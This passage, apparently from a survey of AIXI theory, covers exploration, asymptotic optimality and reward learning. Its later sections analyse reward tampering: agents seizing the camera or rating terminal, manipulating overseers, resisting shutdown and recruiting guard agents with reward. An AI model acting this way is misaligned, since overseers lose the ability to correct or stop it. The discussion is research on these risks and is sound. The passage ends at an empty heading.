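Lattimore and Hutter also proved two limits on weak optimality. A computable deterministic policy can't be weakly optimal, because a computable environment can compute which action the policy will take and reward only the others. The second limit applies to agents that look too far ahead. With discount weights of $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, half of the weight that remains at step $t$ falls after step $2t$. An environment can then place a reward behind a run of Rs that lasts from step $t$ to step $2t$, and an agent that keeps looking for such rewards spends a fixed share of its time searching. No policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal with these weights. But the same weights have the growing horizon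 that lets a Bayesian agent learn in every ergodic Markov decision process, so no one discount function is best for both classes of environment.

### Agents that keep exploring

Several agents reach some form of asymptotic optimality. Most plan as AIXI does, or in a similar way, and add exploration that AIXI would not choose.

| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Takes random actions in bursts that become rarer and longer | Weak, in deterministic environments with geometric discounting |
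| BayesExp | Seeks information for a whole effective horizon when it expects to learn more than a falling threshold | Weak |
| Thompson sampling | Acts as if one randomly drawn environment were the true one | Weak, and in mean |
| Inq | Explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn | Strong, if its horizon stays bounded |
| AIQI | Takes random actions at a fixed rate | Within a chosen margin of strong, given a grain of truth |

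### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling began as a method for slot-machine problems. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter extended it to general environments in 2016. The agent draws one environment at random, using its current weights as the probabilities. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again.

At $\gamma = 0.7$, where AIXI plays L forever, a Thompson sampling agent draws world B with probability 0.2 each time. After 20 draws, the chance that it has never drawn B is about 1 per cent. When it does draw B, it plays R and finds out which world it is in. If it is in A, it still goes on playing R until the horizon ends. At this discount factor, a horizon covering 99 per cent of the discount weight is 13 steps long, so the agent loses 6.5 units of reward. A planner would have stopped after one step and lost 0.5.

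Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, explain why the method works in general. The weight of the true environment never goes to zero, so the agent draws it infinitely often and learns the results of the best policy well. Another environment can keep its weight only if it predicts those results correctly. If it also predicts that a different policy would do even better, the agent will eventually draw that environment and test the prediction, and the environment loses weight when the prediction fails. The agent therefore follows clearly worse policies less and less often. However, it can keep running such tests, each for a whole horizon, so it is not strongly optimal.

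### Inq

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) answered an open question in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* by constructing an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as its effective horizon stays bounded. They call it the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq.

Inq measures what it learns by how far its weights on the candidate environments shift. If an observation leaves the weights unchanged, the information gain is zero. For every length $m$, Inq works out the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain, which the paper calls an expedition. At each step, it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

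$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The first term limits this probability to 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/12 for two-step ones and 1/36 for three-step ones, which keeps the total probability of exploring from exceeding 1. The rest of the time, Inq acts like AIXI.

In the L and R example, playing R once reveals the world, so its expected information gain equals the agent's whole uncertainty, about 0.72 bits, while playing L reveals nothing. With $\eta = 1$, the one-step expedition has a probability of ½ at every step until Inq plays R. Inq then has nothing left to learn and stops exploring.

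At each step, Inq decides again, at random, whether to continue an expedition that it could have begun earlier, so it never commits to finishing one. This is inefficient, because a ten-step expedition requires ten such decisions in a row. But if Inq had to finish every expedition it started, its value would drop sharply at the start of each long one, and it would not be strongly optimal.

The proof relies on Inq having only a finite amount to learn. Its prior weights are proportional to $2^{-K(1+\varepsilon)}$ instead of $2^{-K}$, which makes its initial uncertainty finite. If Inq kept exploring with a substantial probability, it would gain unlimited information, so its exploration probability has to go to zero. This happens only when even the most informative plans would yield almost no new information. At that point the mixture predicts the results of every plan of a given length almost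 correctly, including plans that Inq has never tried. Planning with these predictions gives nearly the best value still attainable. AIXI lacks this property because its predictions become accurate only for the actions it takes.

Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class. They also note that no computable policy can be strongly optimal in it, even if the policy acts at random, so Inq is no more usable as a program than AIXI is.

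### AIQI, an agent without a model of its world

All these agents predict percepts and then plan. Practical reinforcement learning often skips both steps and learns directly which actions lead to high returns. Kim and Lee proved that a universal agent can do this too. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), predicts its own return for each available action. With probability $\tau$ it takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest predicted return.

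To make these predictions, AIQI mixes many candidate predictors, much as AIXI mixes environments. Each predictor takes the history and the next action and gives a probability for every possible return. The return is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels, so the return from a step isn't available until $H$ steps later. AIQI therefore has $N$ separate mixtures, where $N$ is at least $H$, and uses them in turn. Each mixture learns only from the returns of every $N$th step, which are all complete by the time it is used again.

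For any margin $\varepsilon$, the settings can be chosen so that the long-run shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires at least 1,000 levels, a random action at most once in 1,000 steps, a return horizon of 66 steps and at least 104 mixtures.

The proof first shows that AIQI's return predictions become accurate for all actions, not only the one it rates highest, because random exploration gives every action some probability at every step. From then on, AIQI can gain very little by changing a single action and then following its usual policy. The proof then adds up these small possible gains over many future steps. Discounting makes rewards beyond those steps negligible, so even a completely different policy could do only slightly better.

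The guarantee sets no limit on how long this takes. In the world where three Rs in a row unlock a prize, an agent that prefers L but takes a random action once in 1,000 steps plays R with probability 0.0005 on each step. The probability that it plays R on any three given steps in a row is about one in eight billion.

The theorem also assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the candidate predictors include the one that gives the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. Those returns depend on what AIQI will do later, which depends on its predictors, so the assumption refers to itself. Reflective oracles, which a later section explains, make the assumption possible to satisfy. It is more demanding than AIXI's assumption, which is only that the true environment is in its class.

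AIQI also has a weakness that AIXI does not share. With discounting, a self-optimising policy has to act well even when a different policy produced its history, and Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can fail to do so. In a simple case of their construction, the agent acts in two-step episodes. Playing action 1 twice earns a reward of 1, playing action 1 and then something else earns 0, and starting with any other action earns 0.3. The policy that produced the history often started with action 1, but followed it with a second 1 only 15 per cent of the time. AIQI therefore learns that starting with action 1 earns 0.15 on average and that starting with another action earns 0.3, so it prefers another action. Both figures are correct for the old policy, but an agent that always played action 1 would earn 1 in every episode. An agent that had learned the rules of the environment could work this out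 by planning.

### Early experiments

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reported the first experiments to compare many of these agents. The experiments placed approximations of the agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One tile had a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The penalty was 1 for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. The agent could sense only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall. Each agent planned six steps ahead using 600 simulated futures and a discount factor of 0.99, and scores were averaged over 50 runs.

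Thompson sampling did worse than the approximation of AIXI, although it has the better guarantee. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons. The Thompson sampling agent draws one possible location of the dispenser, goes there and waits until the planning horizon ends, which is a slow way to search a maze. And if the location is more than six steps away, the planner can't find the reward for going there, so the agent does nothing useful. The AIXI agent kept moving, because every empty tile it visited made the remaining tiles more likely to hold the dispenser. When both agents could plan ten steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds per action, the gap narrowed.

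AIXI also tended to stop exploring in the experiments. With either of the two model classes in the study, the agent had effectively stopped by about step 150. It explored more of the maze when it was uncertain about the walls and the number of dispensers than when it was uncertain only about the location of one dispenser. In one 20-by-20 maze with several dispensers, it settled for a poor one and never found the best.

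Cohen and colleagues later used the same software to test Inq. Inq and BayesExp did about equally well in both 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids. Thompson sampling did about as well as they did in the smaller grids but worse in the larger ones.

These results are weak evidence about the theorems. At a discount factor of 0.99, the next six steps carry only about 6 per cent of the total weight, so the agents were far more short-sighted than the theory assumes. The candidate environments were also a small set of mazes rather than all computable worlds.

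Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with an earlier approximation of AIXI. Both used context tree weighting, a fast Bayesian method for predicting bits, but only the AIXI version simulated possible futures to plan. The tests were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with an exploitable habit, a three-card form of poker, and a 4-by-4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI did better in all three for the same amount of computing time, because it needed much less time per action. The AIXI version can reach optimal play, but it needs orders of magnitude more computation. These tests don't check AIQI's theorem, because the proof requires $N$ to be larger than $H$, and here they were equal.

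### The price of exploring everything

Asymptotic optimality compares how well the agent does with the best that any policy could do from the agent's current history. An agent whose own actions have left it no chance of further reward has a shortfall of zero, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out when they introduced the definitions, and they thought it unavoidable in worlds where some mistakes are permanent.

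The L and R example with the third world, where playing R once makes every later reward 0, shows how much reward the agent can lose this way. The table gives the long-run reward per step.

| True world | Weight | Agent told the world in advance | AIXI | Thompson sampling or Inq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third world | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

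AIXI always plays L, even in world B, where it could do better, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Thompson sampling and Inq eventually try R with probability 1. They count as asymptotically optimal in all three worlds, although they lose everything in the third. By the agent's own weights, meeting this standard reduces its expected reward by 0.2 units per step.

In *Curiosity Killed*, Cohen and colleagues proved that this danger is general. An event that an agent might bring about is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring from which a fixed, computable plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every such event either happens or stops being accessible, with probability 1. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent is either destroyed or loses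 the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, and argue that it would mean a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world, since people and autopilots normally have many ways to destroy themselves.

The reasoning resembles the proof about deterministic policies. If an agent tried a certain plan only finitely often, there could be a world that fits its whole history but where trying the plan once more brings the maximum reward for ever. The agent would never find out, so it would not be optimal in that world. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to try the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

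The theorem assumes that the true world is not a heaven, a world in which some course of action gives nearly the maximum reward for ever. An agent already in a heaven would have nothing to gain from a hidden prize and could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that, even without this assumption, their conclusion holds for all asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming an ergodic world, where the agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world, because the assumption excludes catastrophes. Their theorem gives no timescale for the agent's destruction, and it applies only to agents that have to succeed in every computable world. An agent that rules out some hidden prizes in advance can avoid trying dangerous plans, but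 it has no guarantee of success in worlds where those prizes exist.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who can choose its actions. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of handing over control goes to zero. In a simple environment with permanent mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. It has no guarantee of finding rewards the mentor would never have sought, and its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

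## Does the theory amount to trial and error on a supervisor's approval?

The agents in the previous section learn by trying actions and seeing what reward follows. If people hand out the rewards, as Hutter expected they eventually would, the whole theory can look like a description of animal training. The argument for this deflationary view has three premises:

1. The agent learns its goal only from reward.
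2. A supervisor supplies the reward.
3. The theorems show only that the agent comes to do whatever earns reward.

The argument's conclusion is that the theory describes trial and error on a supervisor's approval. This version is a reconstruction. The critics who come closest each make only part of the argument, and most are not writing about AIXI.

### Who argues something like this

*The Problem with AIXI*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, comes closest to saying directly that the theory amounts to trial and error on a supervisor's approval. It describes a computable version of AIXI as "just trying to get you to press the happy fun button", where "you" are the supervisor and pressing the button gives the reward. But it also describes the agent as modelling which of its outputs will make people reward it, and an agent with such a model doesn't have to find out everything by trial.

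Richard Loosemore's *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* criticizes reinforcement learning as trial and error. Loosemore traces it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by connections between stimuli, actions and rewards. When a rat presses a lever by chance and gets a food pellet, the connection between lever and pressing gets stronger, without the rat planning or understanding anything. He objects that nobody solves an equation this way, because a student would first have to find the same solution by chance among quintillions of possible actions. He directs this objection at any AI that reinforcement learning controls as a whole.

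The physicist David Deutsch writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that "a stream of externally imposed rewards and punishments" would be poison to a program capable of general thought. In another essay, *Creative blocks*, he argues that the Bayesian view of minds permits only a behaviouristic account of values, in which experience reinforces the values it rewards. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) responds to a different theory, the proposal by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton that reward maximisation can explain knowledge, perception, language and much else. Glukhov sees an overlap between that theory and radical behaviourism.

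Hutter's own writing gives the critics some support. In his 2012 survey, he lists behaviourism among the fields connected with the theory and reports that an approximation of AIXI learned several games "by trial and error".

### What a reward changes

AIXI learns from a percept by changing the weights of the candidate programs. It has no mechanism like the one in the behaviourist account, where a reward strengthens the action that came before it. A low reward can support a program as strongly as a high reward can. In the earlier slot-machine example, once the two candidates have equal weight, a failure to pay shifts the weights as far as a payout does, but in the opposite direction. The agent then works out its best plan under the new weights, and that plan may begin with an action it has never tried.

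The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* compares the agent to a scientist who develops a model of the environment while interacting with it. The comparison also shows why Deutsch's remark about values doesn't fit AIXI. Experience changes AIXI's beliefs about how to get reward, but its aim is always to get the largest total reward.

Readers of Loosemore's essay made a similar reply. One said that the simplest kind of reinforcement learning predicts the future reward of each action and takes the highest-scoring one, and that any method of prediction will do. Another cited the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which counts any method that solves the problem of maximising reward as reinforcement learning. Loosemore answered that this prediction and planning is extra machinery. In his account, psychologists gave up on behaviourism because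 the extra machinery was producing the behaviour and the reward mechanism had become pointless.

He is right that AIXI mostly predicts and plans, since those two tasks take up nearly the whole equation. But the reward determines what the planning is for. If an agent believes that pressing the button under the lit lamp brings reward, and the rule changes so that pressing the other button does, the same machinery will learn to press the other button. The field's name may add to the confusion. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, another LessWrong essay, suggests that "reinforcement learning" comes from much simpler agents that did depend on being reinforced, whereas Hutter's version seems "arbitrarily general".

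### Sixteen doors and a note

Suppose opening one of 16 doors gives a reward of 1 and opening any other gives 0. The rewarded door changes at random every round, and before each choice a note names one door. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the notes always name the rewarded door, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that they name a door at random.

On the first round, the named door pays with probability

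$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 0.53$$

A blind guess succeeds with probability 1/16, or about 0.06. So the agent opens the named door, and its first choice is more than eight times as likely to succeed as a guess.

If the named door pays, the probability that the notes are accurate rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{16}} = \tfrac{16}{17} \approx 0.94$$

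The next note is then also right with probability 0.94, which includes the small chance that notes are random and this one is right by luck. After two accurate notes, the probability is above 0.99. If the first note is wrong, the agent rejects the hypothesis that notes are accurate and goes back to guessing.

An agent that only became more likely to choose doors that had given a reward would never do better than 1 in 16, because the rewarded door keeps changing. A more capable learner might keep a separate record for each combination of note and door. If the notes are accurate, this learner still has to find the right door for each of the 16 notes separately. Trying the doors one after another, it opens an average of 7.5 wrong doors per note, or 120 in all. The Bayesian agent opens none, because it treats all 16 notes as cases of a single rule.

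The agent can even learn the rule without acting. Suppose it spends the first two rounds behind a window, where it can see the notes and which door pays someone else, but can't choose a door or receive a reward. If both notes are accurate and the agent assumes the doors would pay it too, its first choice will be right with probability above 0.99. Observation also provides more information than reward here. An accurate note provides four bits, enough to identify one door in 16, while the reward for a blind guess provides about a third of a bit on average.

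A written instruction, like the note, is evidence about future reward, and the agent follows it only as long as it expects more reward from doing so. Suppose the agent also considers a third possibility, that whoever writes the notes always names a door that gives no reward. It will still open the named door unless it thinks this kind of liar is more than 15 times as likely as an honest writer.

The example assumes that the agent can read the notes. AIXI would have to learn to read from scratch, but Hutter argues that someone can give it knowledge in any format that a short program can interpret. He remarks that this blurs the line between building knowledge into AIXI and training it.

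### Rewards without a supervisor

The equation for AIXI contains a reward but no supervisor. In the door example, a mechanism delivers the reward without anyone's approval. For a robot living among people, Hutter suggests a reward that combines the robot's own condition, such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from teachers. One contributor to *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection of mailing-list posts on Hutter's website, argues that it doesn't always matter what quantity the agent maximises, because the theory works in roughly the same way for many such quantities.

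Removing the supervisor doesn't answer Deutsch, though, because a payout mechanism also imposes rewards from outside. Deutsch holds that a general intelligence has to be able to choose its own objectives. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation, or invent a different game. AIXI would lose a game on purpose only if it expected more total reward from losing, and it can never conclude that reward isn't worth having. If Deutsch is right, AIXI lacks part of what general intelligence requires. Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, similarly wonders whether a fixation on reward is a feature of early minds that live with scarcity, though he calls his thoughts speculative. Both objections concern where goals come from, and neither gives a reason to think that AIXI pursues its goal by trial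 and error.

Deutsch has another objection that does concern learning. He argues that Bayesian updating can at best choose among existing guesses, not generate new ones. For example, someone who watches a person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to come up with the idea that the person is making a fire. AIXI avoids this problem only because it starts with every computable hypothesis and gives each one some weight. A real computer can't hold all those hypotheses, so anyone who builds an approximation has to give it some way of finding good candidates, and Deutsch's objection applies fully there.

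### What the theorems promise

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected value under the agent's prior from the first action onwards, so the remaining premise, that the theorems show only that the agent comes to do whatever earns reward, misdescribes Bayes-optimality. This holds even for an agent that lives for one step and so cannot learn from trials. In the example of the sixteen doors, opening the named door is the Bayes-optimal choice for an agent that will only ever open one.

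AIXI may also stop exploring before it finds the best action, and under the dogmatic prior of Leike and Hutter it can follow a poor policy for its whole life. The premise that an agent "comes to do whatever earns reward" therefore describes Thompson sampling or Inq better than AIXI, and even they learn what earns reward by testing predictions about their environment rather than by strengthening actions.

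### Learning how a grader judges

In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued by email that there was a fair challenge that people could meet and AIXI-tl could not. AIXI-tl is Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, which considers only programs of length at most $l$ that take at most time $t` per action. Shane Legg guessed that the challenge might be to judge whether each of a series of mathematical statements is true, with a reward for correct answers. Some of the statements would be Gödel statements, which are true but unprovable in a formal system if that system is consistent.

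Yudkowsky replied that AIXI-tl would do well on this test. Gödel's theorem shows that if a system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true but unprovable in that system, and the system can prove this conditional. People believe that the usual systems are consistent by induction, because no one has found a contradiction, and AIXI-tl can do induction too. He expected it to start by inferring something like an ordinary proof system from the first few statements. Once it lost reward over a Gödel statement, it would infer a more complex procedure that judged such statements true. In the limit, it would arrive at the grader's procedure. It would match the grader perfectly if a program within its limits of length and time could imitate the grader. Otherwise it would do at least as well as any person with the same limits could from a similar pattern of rewards.

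He even expected it to be better than people at spotting Gödel statements. A person who had answered "true" to a long run of them might also say "true" to one about their own answers, which would make it false.

Yudkowsky gave no proof, but his reasoning follows from how the agent learns. It counts against the trial-and-error reading, because an agent that has inferred the grader's procedure can answer statements it has never seen. It also supports the premise that the agent learns its goal from reward, because the agent learns the grader's procedure rather than mathematics itself. If the grader always marks a certain kind of true statement as false, the agent will learn to call those statements false because that answer earns the reward, even if textbooks among its observations teach it that they are true.

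### Approval as the thing to maximise

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has proposed an agent that is based on approval. This "approval-directed" agent takes the action that its overseer would rate highest. In one version, it learns to predict the ratings from examples. A critic objected that this version looks a lot like AIXI with a horizon of one step, which maximises only its next reward. Both might learn that they would get the highest score by seizing the terminal where the overseer enters ratings and entering the maximum.

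Christiano agreed that the version that learns from examples shares some of the bad behaviour of one-step AIXI. He also thought one-step AIXI was much less dangerous than long-horizon AIXI, because it would seize the terminal only if it could do so within a single step. The critic doubted that this was much protection, because what counts as a single step depends on the model the agent has learned. A single action might cut off the terminal immediately and then take as long as needed to enter a high rating.

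Christiano's main reply was that the two agents make different comparisons. An action can affect its own rating in two ways. It is the action that the overseer rates, and it may also change how the overseer rates things. One-step AIXI takes both effects into account, and the approval-directed agent only the former. In Christiano's example, action X causes the overseer to raise all ratings by 0.2, but the overseer always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. With some illustrative starting values, the ratings might look like this:

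| | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent does X | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| If the agent does Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |

One-step AIXI compares the rating X gets if the agent does X (0.7) with the rating Y gets if the agent does Y (0.6), so it chooses X. The approval-directed agent compares ratings within a row. Y is rated higher in both rows, so the agent chooses Y regardless of which action it expects to take. This requires the overseer to also rate actions the agent doesn't take.

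The critic then asked about an argument that would change the overseer's values and make the overseer approve of having received it. Suppose the overseer would normally give 0.9 to doing nothing and 0.1 to presenting the argument, but after hearing it would give 0.1 to doing nothing and 1 to presenting it. One-step AIXI compares 0.9 with 1 and presents the argument. The approval-directed agent first estimates the probability $p$ that the overseer will have heard the argument when giving the ratings. Its expected ratings are

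$$\text{do nothing: } 0.9 - 0.8p \qquad\qquad \text{present the argument: } 0.1 + 0.9p$$

so it presents the argument if $p$ is above about 0.47. If it expects to present the argument, it has a reason to do so, and the expectation can fulfil itself. Christiano accepted this and relied more on two other safeguards. The designer can keep each action too small to contain a whole attack, or can define approval as the rating the overseer would give if the action had not happened. In the example, the latter leaves only the ratings of 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent does nothing.

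Even when every reward is an overseer's rating, AIXI with a long horizon does not maximise the approval of each action. It will take an action it expects the overseer to rate badly if this leads to higher ratings later. The approval-directed agent does aim for approval of each action, but trial and error describes it poorly too, because it can learn from ratings of actions nobody has tried.

### Where the argument holds

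The agent does largely have to learn its goal from reward. Suppose it has watched through the window for a hundred rounds, without seeing anyone receive a reward, and knows that a red ball lies behind the door named in the note. It considers two rules equally likely: either choosing the door with the ball gives a reward, or choosing any other door does. More watching won't show which rule is right. The agent can find out by choosing a door and seeing whether it gets a reward. This trial provides only one bit of information, but the agent can't act well without it.

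The agent can learn about its goal from later observations without another trial. If the notes have long been right about rewards, and the agent reads in a new one that from tomorrow only the doors without the ball will give a reward, it will change its behaviour tomorrow. But it trusts the note only because its earlier rewards, or its prior, connect notes with rewards. In the door example, the connection came from the prior, which assigned probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the named door gives a reward.

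The agent also needs trials when its observations don't determine what an action will do. If the door with the reward stays the same and there are no notes, the agent has to open 8.5 doors on average to find it, however well it plans. AIXI would begin with almost no knowledge of our world, and Hutter concludes that it would need a teacher to guide it at first, because otherwise it would run out of battery. He thinks a fairly crude teacher would be enough, as long as the rewards tend to favor the right behavior.

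Learning by trial and error fails when a mistake is permanent. *The Problem with AIXI* considers a supervisor who tries to keep the agent away from a cliff by punishing it more the closer it gets to the edge. The agent notices that the supervisor's hands approach the punishment button before each punishment, and it suspects that without the hands there would be no punishment. If it gets a chance to approach the edge unsupervised, it will find that no punishment comes. It has learned how the supervisor behaves without learning what would happen if it fell.

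Observations can sometimes provide information that the punishments do not. Suppose one of the 16 doors destroys whoever opens it, and a warning sign names a door. As with the notes, the agent thinks the signs are equally likely to be accurate or random. Without a sign, every door carries a risk of 6.25 per cent. With a sign, the risk at each of the 15 doors it does not name falls to about 3.1 per cent. If the agent has already seen another robot destroyed behind a door that an earlier sign named, the risk at each of those 15 doors falls to about 0.4 per cent. This last figure assumes the agent expects a door that destroys another robot to destroy the agent too.

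## Would the agent pursue the reward signal instead of what the supervisor wants?

The cleaning robot in the earlier example learns to make the floor look clean to its supervisor, because that is what earns reward. A capable planner could go further and resort to reward tampering, by interfering with the camera, the cable or the supervisor. Several writers argue that AIXI would do this. Their argument has four steps:

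1. People want the reward to track some outcome in the world, but it reaches the agent through a physical channel.
2. As long as the channel works, the agent's past data fit two hypotheses equally well: that reward depends on the outcome, and that it depends on the signal that arrives.
3. The two hypotheses recommend different plans, so an agent with a long future has reason to test which is right.
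4. The test favours the signal, because the agent does receive whatever the channel delivers. From then on, its best plan is to control the channel and stop anyone from taking it back.

### A number on a box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne developed this argument in a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen explains it in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Because the box is always right, the example sets aside the difficulty of measuring what people want.

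The agent's history still fits two hypotheses. Reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera sees. To test them, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the agent's prior and its horizon. Suppose honest work keeps the number on the box at 0.6. Holding up a sheet marked "1" interrupts the work, so the box drops to 0.5 for one step. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent receives 1 at that step and every later one, a gain of 0.4 per step. If it is wrong, the agent loses 0.1 once and goes back to work. The test is worthwhile if the number of steps left is more than a quarter of the odds against the camera hypothesis, so at odds of 99 to 1, 25 steps are enough.

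The calculation changes if people might notice the test and switch the agent off for good. Over a long life, an agent that considers the two hypotheses equally likely will run the test only if the chance of a shutdown is below 25 per cent. At odds of 99 to 1 against the camera hypothesis, the chance has to be below about 0.7 per cent. A longer life no longer favours testing, because it increases the loss from a shutdown as well as the gain from the test. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment with little expected loss.

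He accepts that small-scale tampering would be a poor plan, because people would respond by turning the agent off. The agent therefore does best if it can first make sure nobody can intervene. Even then it would keep using resources to protect the camera from unlikely accidents, such as a comet, because each precaution makes maximal reward slightly more certain. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

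The argument rests on six assumptions:

| Assumption | A case where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do | A narrow task that a fixed routine can do well |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that someone has deliberately designed to plan differently |
| It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the intended hypothesis | A chess program |
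| Testing the hypotheses is cheap | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it secure control over its reward | An agent whose actions have no effect outside a sealed room |
| It would beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | An agent no more capable than the people who oppose it |

AIXI meets the first two assumptions by construction. The other four depend on its prior, its horizon and its environment.

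Cohen agrees that an agent with a short horizon is much less dangerous. An agent that cares only about the next hour has little time to seize control of anything, though it might break the clock that ends the hour. He also proposes sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it and counting only the rewards it receives before the door opens. The agent might still deceive that person, but it would gain nothing by influencing what happens outside after the person leaves.

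In his view, using other advanced agents as guards doesn't help if they also maximise reward. An agent that found a way to take control could offer every guard maximal reward forever, and the guards would have no reason to refuse.

### Does simplicity favour the intended hypothesis?

AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, so one could object that it would hardly consider the camera hypothesis. Cohen accepts this objection for chess. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning is much simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on some planet simulates chess and registers the wins, so a rational planner would not try to tell them apart.

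He expects the difference to be much smaller for an agent whose work requires a detailed model of cameras, computers and people. If the agent's model already includes the camera, it takes little extra code to make the reward depend on what the camera records.

In the box example, we can calculate how large the bias would have to be. The table assumes one step per second and no risk of a shutdown.

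| Extra length of the camera hypothesis | Steps needed before a test pays | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 256 | About 4 minutes |
| 20 bits | 262,144 | About 3 days |
| 30 bits | 268 million | About 8.5 years |
| 40 bits | 275 billion | About 8,700 years |

Each further bit doubles the horizon the agent needs. Supervisors might therefore try to make the camera hypothesis longer by blocking the camera themselves from time to time and pressing a button that marks the resulting rewards as invalid. But the agent can then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button, which is only slightly longer. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether moves like this can create a large enough bias.

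AIXI's preference for simpler programs might even favour the hypothesis that reward follows the signal. A program that simulates the room in physical detail already includes the light from the box to the camera and the current from the camera to the agent. To make the reward follow the box regardless of what the camera records, the program would need an extra rule that bypasses this chain.

The intended hypothesis, that reward always equals the number on the box, is also false, so an accident can refute it even if the agent never tests it. Suppose the box shows 0.3, but a smudge on the lens causes the agent to receive a reward of 0.8. If the agent can work out from other observations that the box showed 0.3, this one reward rules out the hypothesis. Some such fault is likely over a long life, so a bias towards the intended hypothesis can delay tampering but cannot reliably prevent it.

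### A picture of a puppy

An online exchange in 2012 used a simpler example. A camera supplies the agent's input, and the reward is high when the image shows a happy puppy. If the agent can only move around a laboratory, it will follow the puppy. If it also has a printer and some tape, it will get more reward by taping a printed picture of a happy puppy to the camera.

A critic objected that "change the input wires" is not an option inside the formalism. A program that searches for a proof of a theorem has only possible proofs as options, so it cannot switch to an easier theorem. An agent also wouldn't normally gain by replacing its reward function, since it would judge the replacement by its current function. The person who proposed the example replied that the function stays the same and only the image changes.

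The reply is correct about the tape. If AIXI's outputs move a robot arm, some sequence of them tapes a picture to the camera, and any program that models the room correctly will predict high rewards afterwards. The formalism doesn't need a special option for this, just as it doesn't need one for following the puppy. But the critic is right about changes to the agent itself. AIXI's computation takes place outside its environment, so none of its actions can alter it. (A later section covers agents that are part of their world.)

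In *Learning What to Value*, an online discussion thread (Tyler, 2011), Curt Welch argued that any machine people actually build must have hardware that calculates the value the machine maximises. He thought that calling this hardware part of the agent makes no difference, because a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it could modify the hardware. Tyler agreed that such machines are likely to tamper with it unless their designers take special care, but not that all of them would. He also saw an advantage in placing the evaluation inside the agent, because the designers can then build in the goal and the agent doesn't have to infer it from a signal.

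An agent that only looks at its picture could still have a reason to interfere with people. In the 2012 exchange, the proposer of the example imagined an asteroid that will destroy the machine in 2036. Deflecting the asteroid would protect the agent's future rewards, and so would stopping a person who plans to unplug it. This assumes that the agent expects its destruction to end its rewards, and AIXI may not expect that.

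### The delusion box

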